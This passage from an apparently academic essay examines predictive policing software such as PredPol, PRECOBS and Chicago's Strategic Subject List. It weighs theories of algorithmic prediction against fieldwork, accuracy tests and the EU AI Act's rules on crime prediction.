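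Ciston and colleagues note that CivicScape left low-level drug offences out of its data because of concerns about bias. But CivicScape still depended on what police and residents reported. In Philadelphia it used calls to 311, the city's number for non-emergency requests, so a resident's report of a broken street lamp might bring a patrol car to the street.

### Where the models measure distance

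The reconstruction also raises a problem for the term "between-ness". Aradau and Blanke write that algorithms can make decisions only after partitioning the feature space and calculating the betweenness of its points. In their own experiment, only the clustering groups crimes by how near they are to each other. It does so on an ordinary map, and they treat this step as the older kind of hotspot policing. The decision tree, which they present as the move to real prediction, uses no distances. A neural network does not require distances between records either, since it multiplies features by weights, adds up the results and repeats this in layers.

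The looser sense of between-ness, in which boundaries merely depend on other records, cannot by itself distinguish big data from older statistics, because every claim also affects an insurer's average.

The term fits anomaly detection much better. An outlier is by definition far from other points, and in a network of phone calls, the shortest path between two people is the one with the fewest links. (Network analysts already use "betweenness" differently, for how often a point lies on the shortest paths between other points.) The concept arguably fits the NSA better than the police, although the 2017 article uses predictive policing as its main example.

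### From foreseeing the future to organising the day

In 2017 Aradau and Blanke emphasised the promise of insight into unknown futures. Five years later, they treated algorithmic decisions as mundane work. They drew on the philosopher Günther Anders, who in 1959 wrote to Claude Eatherly, a pilot who had taken part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders argued that pressing the button was so slight an act that the pilot could almost be said to have done nothing, yet 200,000 people died. He thought industrial work in general splits actions into steps so small that the people who carry them out cannot picture the result.

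The authors noticed something similar in their own project, though they do not claim that algorithms have caused destruction on that scale. Each choice of features or methods looked trivial and often depended on which data they could get. By the end, they found it hard to separate what they had decided from what the software had produced. In 2007, by contrast, Aradau and van Munster had described a minister who makes the decision when expert knowledge reaches its limit.

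The authors rely on other researchers for their remark that predictions mainly change officers' routines. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, concluded in a report that predictive policing is about "implementing business processes". Simon Egbert and Matthias Leese, who studied it in Germany and Switzerland, found that departments adjusted the number of alerts to avoid overloading their patrols, so the alerts depended partly on how many officers were free.

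This makes the theory more believable, but it weakens the claim that big data has its own time/space. If officers mainly notice a new schedule, between-ness may describe the software better than the policing. A schedule that fixes where officers should be at each hour also looks rather like discipline, with the police under supervision.

*Reading Algorithmic reason* (Bellanova, Burns and colleagues, 2024) is a forum on the book in the journal *Political Geography*, and Aradau and Blanke contributed to the discussion. Mignot-Mahdavi, an international lawyer who took part, also reviewed the book at length in *Anti-Solutionism and Anti-Formalism in Global Algorithmic Governance Studies* (2024). She admires the case studies but rejects the claim that algorithms overcome the division between governing individuals and governing populations. She argues that trying to know every detail about everyone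 strengthens the division. She adds that Foucault had already described this ambition in *Discipline and Punish*.

Mignot-Mahdavi also asks whether Aradau and Blanke needed the concept of "algorithmic reason", and suspects that they wanted a single term for very different practices. Between-ness fits decision trees poorly, which gives her some support. Her historical objection is less damaging, because officials can pursue an old ambition with a new technique. Faucher's supervisor checked each boy against a timetable that all the boys knew, whereas SKYNET compared phone users with one another, and Zaidan could not have read any rule that would have kept him out of its results.

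## Predictive policing in practice since 2017, and rival explanations

While the NSA kept SKYNET secret, American police forces were buying predictive software openly. Scholars disagreed about what was new in this software. Aradau and Blanke thought it was the calculation, which places people and streets by their relations to other data points. Two other scholars, writing at about the same time, looked for the novelty elsewhere.

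### Pre-emption and paranoia

In *To Preempt a Thief*, the media scholar Andrejevic (2017) was mainly worried about the questions that police and politicians stop asking once they have predictive policing software. Andrejevic distinguishes prevention, which tries to change the conditions that lead to theft, from pre-emption, which puts an officer in the right car park just before a theft happens. The stock example comes from Santa Cruz, California, an early customer of the company PredPol. An officer was eating lunch in a car park because the software had listed it for that shift. The officer saw two women trying to break into cars and arrested them. In the *New York Times* version, however, which Andrejevic, Dencik and Treré (2020) retell in *From pre-emption to slowness*, the women were peering into cars, and the police arrested them over outstanding warrants and drugs.

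A program called HunchLab illustrates the worry better. It combined crime records with the locations of bars and churches, the dates of home games and the phases of the moon. Its results showed that aggravated assaults in Chicago were less common on windy days and that car thefts in Philadelphia were more common near schools. A police department can use such patterns to direct patrols without asking what causes them, and Andrejevic thinks public debate about causes declines as a result. The evidence for this is thin. Andrejevic points out that a federal grant programme that had supported community crime prevention shrank after 2001 and was replaced in 2004 by one focused on equipment and training. But PredPol only came to market in 2012, well after the funding had changed.

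Andrejevic, like Aradau and Blanke in their account of between-ness, describes software that searches for patterns in a whole population rather than starting from a suspect. The two accounts differ over data and discipline. Andrejevic expects pre-emption to push agencies towards collecting everything, whereas between-ness doesn't require all the data, because a feature space can have three axes or three thousand. Andrejevic also argues that pre-emption takes over where deterrence has failed, because it assumes that criminals will ignore warnings. But Chicago's police used their predictions to warn people. They visited Robert McDaniel, aged 22, to tell him that they were watching him, and Andrejevic concedes that this looks like discipline.

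McDaniel was on Chicago's Strategic Subject List, the main example in the second account. Sheehey (2018), in *Algorithmic paranoia*, calls predictive policing a "temporal governmentality", meaning that it governs people by arranging how their past, present and future relate. The list scored people from 0 to 500 on their risk of being involved in violence, as victim or attacker, and a score of 250 was enough for extra police attention. A version the city had to release after a legal dispute covered about 400,000 people and used eight variables, including age at the latest arrest and the number of times someone had been shot. Police and social workers delivered letters to some people with high scores, warning that prosecutors would seek the highest possible charges after any new arrest.

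Sheehey calls this style paranoid because the police treat a possible crime as though it were bound to happen, and can never act too early. The list did not use race, but about 90% of the 154 people with the maximum score were Black. Sheehey concludes that records of past policing limited the futures of some people but not others. This is also an objection to explaining everything by pre-emption, which supposedly breaks with the past, because Chicago's predictions were based on past records.

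Paranoia is a poor description of a department that ranked threats and ignored most of them, though. Chicago delivered roughly 1,400 letters between 2013 and 2016, or about one for every 285 people with a score. The racial disparity is also harder to interpret than Sheehey allows. Two of the eight variables count how often a person has been a victim of violence, so the disparity may reflect both biased arrests and who gets shot. The RAND Corporation's evaluation of the first version supports Sheehey better. It found that people on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting but may have been more likely to be arrested for one.

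Sheehey, like Aradau and Blanke, starts from Foucault and writes about time, but Sheehey expects the software to repeat old patterns, while Aradau and Blanke stress that it can mark places and people with no record. Adding up weighted variables does not require measuring any distance between people. Between-ness does explain one feature of the early list that paranoia leaves out. The list also drew on information about people's contacts, so someone's position could depend on what the police had recorded about a friend.

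### A daily rhythm

Aradau and Blanke, who had not spent time in police stations, argued in 2017 that predictive software matters less for foreseeing the future than for decisions taken almost in real time. In *Criminal Futures* (2021), Egbert and Leese quote this claim and then describe police forces that did not work that way. They studied seven German and four Swiss forces between 2016 and 2019. They held 62 interviews with people from programmers to patrol officers, collected 378 documents and sat with analysts as they used the software.

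Six of the forces used PRECOBS, a commercial program that predicts home burglaries. It relies on the finding that professional burglars often strike again nearby within a few days. Its makers promote it as fast, but the data arrive slowly. Some families discover a burglary only when they return from holiday, and some victims wait five days before calling the police. The officer writing the report at three in the morning has to choose among some 50 codes related to residential burglary. One analyst described the resulting work as sorting out, case by case, whether a brother had smashed the piggy bank or a stranger had kicked in the door.

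The forces' analysts checked the night's reports before running the software between ten and eleven in the morning, and had alerts ready 15 to 30 minutes later. Waiting for these checks did little harm, because a burglar who works at dusk in winter will probably come back at dusk, which gives the police about 20 hours. One force added an evening run but soon found that it was of little use. An officer compared the alerts to a weather forecast, which people want in the morning and do not want constantly updated.

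This is a serious problem for the claim about near-real-time decisions, at least for burglary. The software made a difference because earlier forecasts had often reached patrols after the burglar had moved on. But burglars' habits and police shifts determined the interval that mattered, and a faster computer would not have shortened it.

British police came closer to fulfilling the promise. Andrejevic and colleagues studied two cases using documents and interviews with managers and frontline staff. One was a national unit that searched social media for signs of disorder before protests. The other was Avon and Somerset Police in south-west England. This force had piloted the data software Qlik Sense in 2016 and used it to build more than 30 applications for scoring offenders, mapping crime and assessing staff. It also had what its staff called a "24/7 live cell", which continuously sent analyses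 to different teams.

Even there, people slowed things down. Officers insisted that the model was one tool among several and that professional judgement came first. Andrejevic and colleagues interpret this as a defence of slowness, meaning the time people need to reflect and disagree. Their own findings make that hopeful reading difficult. Officers who departed from the model had to record and explain the decision, while those who followed it apparently did not. Managers also traced gaps in the data to individual officers and held them responsible. Police who say they remain in charge may be describing their formal authority more than their daily work.

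### Where the alerts come from

The other half of the 2017 claim concerns new hotspots. PRECOBS compares a few details of each burglary, including the time, the address, the method of entry and what was stolen, with preset trigger criteria. If enough criteria match, it issues an alert for the surrounding area. A street with no burglaries can fall inside an alert, but only because there has just been one nearby, not because PRECOBS has searched the city for streets that resemble high-crime ones.

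In the German and Swiss police forces, an analyst checked each automatic alert and rejected it if, for instance, the only thing missing was a television that an ex-partner had come to collect. The closest precedent is GAMIN, the French system for screening infants, in which a person also checked each alert. The concept of between-ness adds little to an explanation of the police alerts, since the relevant distance is physical distance, measured in metres.

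Kaufmann (2019), in *Who connects the dots?*, shows how far other products differ. Kaufmann studied seven software models and interviewed 11 people, including developers, programmers, police staff and other experts. Some developers wanted as much data as possible. One thought sales of headache medicine could be relevant, though he added that most countries do not record them and probably should not. Others used only the type, place and time of each crime, because more data made the software harder to manage. According to one developer, customers decide what they want to forecast before anybody looks at the data. The study covers how people build the software more than how police patrol with it. With only 11 interviews across several countries, it is better evidence of variety than of what is typical, but that variety is enough to rule out any single geometry behind "predictive policing".

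Egbert and Leese better support another part of the theory, that partitions are somewhat arbitrary. Software flags more possible burglary series than a human analyst would, and each alert stays active for about a week, so alerts pile up. One analyst had 20 at once and, with no criteria for ranking them, picked some at random. Senior analysts adjusted the software's settings to keep the number manageable, so whether a street counted as risky depended on how many alerts there were elsewhere in the city.

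### What patrols do with an alert

The forces could not easily find out whether officers acted on the alerts. Police unions and privacy law prevented them from tracking patrol cars, and one manager suspected that some colleagues put the handout in a back pocket and forgot it. Most officers told Egbert and Leese that they tried to visit the areas but often had no time, because on busy shifts they drove from one call to the next.

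When they did go, they drove more slowly, turned the radio down and opened the window to listen. Most said their work had not fundamentally changed. They were still looking for people who did not seem to belong, and several named cars with Eastern European number plates. Aradau and Blanke had argued that algorithms replace fixed norms with relations between data points. Here officers used a stereotype to pick out cars on streets that the program had selected using relations in space and time.

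The patrols also relied on deterrence, whereas Andrejevic says pre-emption no longer does. The police meant the sight of a marked car to make burglars go elsewhere, and did not expect to catch anyone.

No one knows how well predictive policing worked. Egbert and Leese list one American study in which patrols guided by an algorithm reduced crime more than other patrols did, another in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no reduction, and German evaluations that could not establish an effect. Every force they studied nevertheless decided to continue with predictive policing in some form. In several states, politicians had promised quick results after burglary rates rose, and one interior minister announced the software during an election campaign. These political pressures can explain the forces' decision without reference to paranoia or geometry.

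### PredPol from Los Angeles to Plainfield

PredPol grew out of work by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, with the city's police. It began selling its software in 2012 and became the best-known company in the field. Its developers reported that, in a test in Los Angeles, patrols based on their model's predictions prevented 4.3 crimes a week in each police division, a fall of 7.4%, compared with about two for patrols based on human analysts' predictions.

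The company kept its code secret, so the sociologist Benbouzid, in *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation*, went to the source of its mathematics. The developers had adapted a method that the French seismologist David Marsan used for earthquakes and their aftershocks. It estimates the rate of crime at a place (x, y) and time t as

λ(x, y, t) = μ(x, y) + Σ g(x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ, t − tᵢ)

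The first term, μ, is the background rate, the usual level of crime at that place. The second adds an amount for each earlier crime i, depending on how far away and how long ago it happened. Suppose a block normally has 0.010 burglaries a day. Yesterday's burglary next door adds 0.004 and one from last week adds 0.001, so today's estimate is 0.015. If there are no more burglaries, the estimate falls back towards 0.010.

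This looks like a good case for between-ness, because the second term consists entirely of distances from other recorded events. Benbouzid therefore asked Marsan to run the method on the open Chicago crime data that PredPol's researchers had used in one of their own papers. In the best model, this "contagion" accounted for only 1.7% of later crimes. The background rate, which is essentially an old-fashioned hotspot map, accounted for nearly all of them. Marsan doubted that the method could do better than such maps. One rerun on one city's data isn't conclusive, and contagion may be stronger for burglary than for crime in general. But the result agrees with Aradau and Blanke's own Chicago models, which also relied heavily on location.

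The Los Angeles Police Department announced in April 2020 that it would stop using PredPol. The police chief cited budget constraints caused by the pandemic, though activists had campaigned against the program for years and the department's inspector general had been unable to establish that it worked. The company renamed itself Geolitica in March 2021.

The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, published the most informative public test in October 2023. Its reporters obtained 23,631 predictions that the software had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018, and compared them with crimes reported to the police. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

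If the police prevent a predicted crime, the prediction looks wrong, as Andrejevic and colleagues noted in 2020. This is a weak defence of Geolitica's low success rate, because The Markup counted only predictions for places that officers had not patrolled, and a Plainfield police captain said that the department had hardly used the software. A better defence is that crime in a given small area during a given shift is very rare, so even a useful forecast will usually miss. The success rate alone does not show whether Geolitica's forecasts were useful, which would require comparing them with randomly chosen areas or a plain map of past crimes. It does show that an officer who followed the predictions would have found nothing on more than 99 visits out of 100. *Wired* reported in September 2023 that Geolitica would close at the end of the year and that SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot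 detector ShotSpotter, was taking over its engineers and some of its technology.

### Laws about people, plans for places

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime from objective, verifiable facts. Police may also use risk scores that combine profiling with other evidence, but the Act classes these as high-risk and requires documentation and human oversight, among other things. Courts and regulators will have to decide how narrowly to read "solely", since a police force could argue that its scores fall outside the ban because they include arrest records and an officer reviews them.

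Predictions about places generally fall outside the ban, as the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 confirm, so PRECOBS would be unaffected. "Politics of prediction" gives a reason to doubt the division between people and places, because a feature space represents both as points to label. The German and Swiss patrols give a more practical reason, because an alert about a neighbourhood contains no names, but the officers sent there decide which drivers look out of place.

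Britain, which is outside the EU, has plans of both kinds. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice project, originally called the "homicide prediction project", that used police and probation data to look for people at risk of killing someone. The ministry said the project was only for research. In August 2025 the government announced an initial £4 million for a map of England and Wales that would show where crime was likely to happen, using data from police, councils and social services. It wanted the map to be running in real time by 2030.
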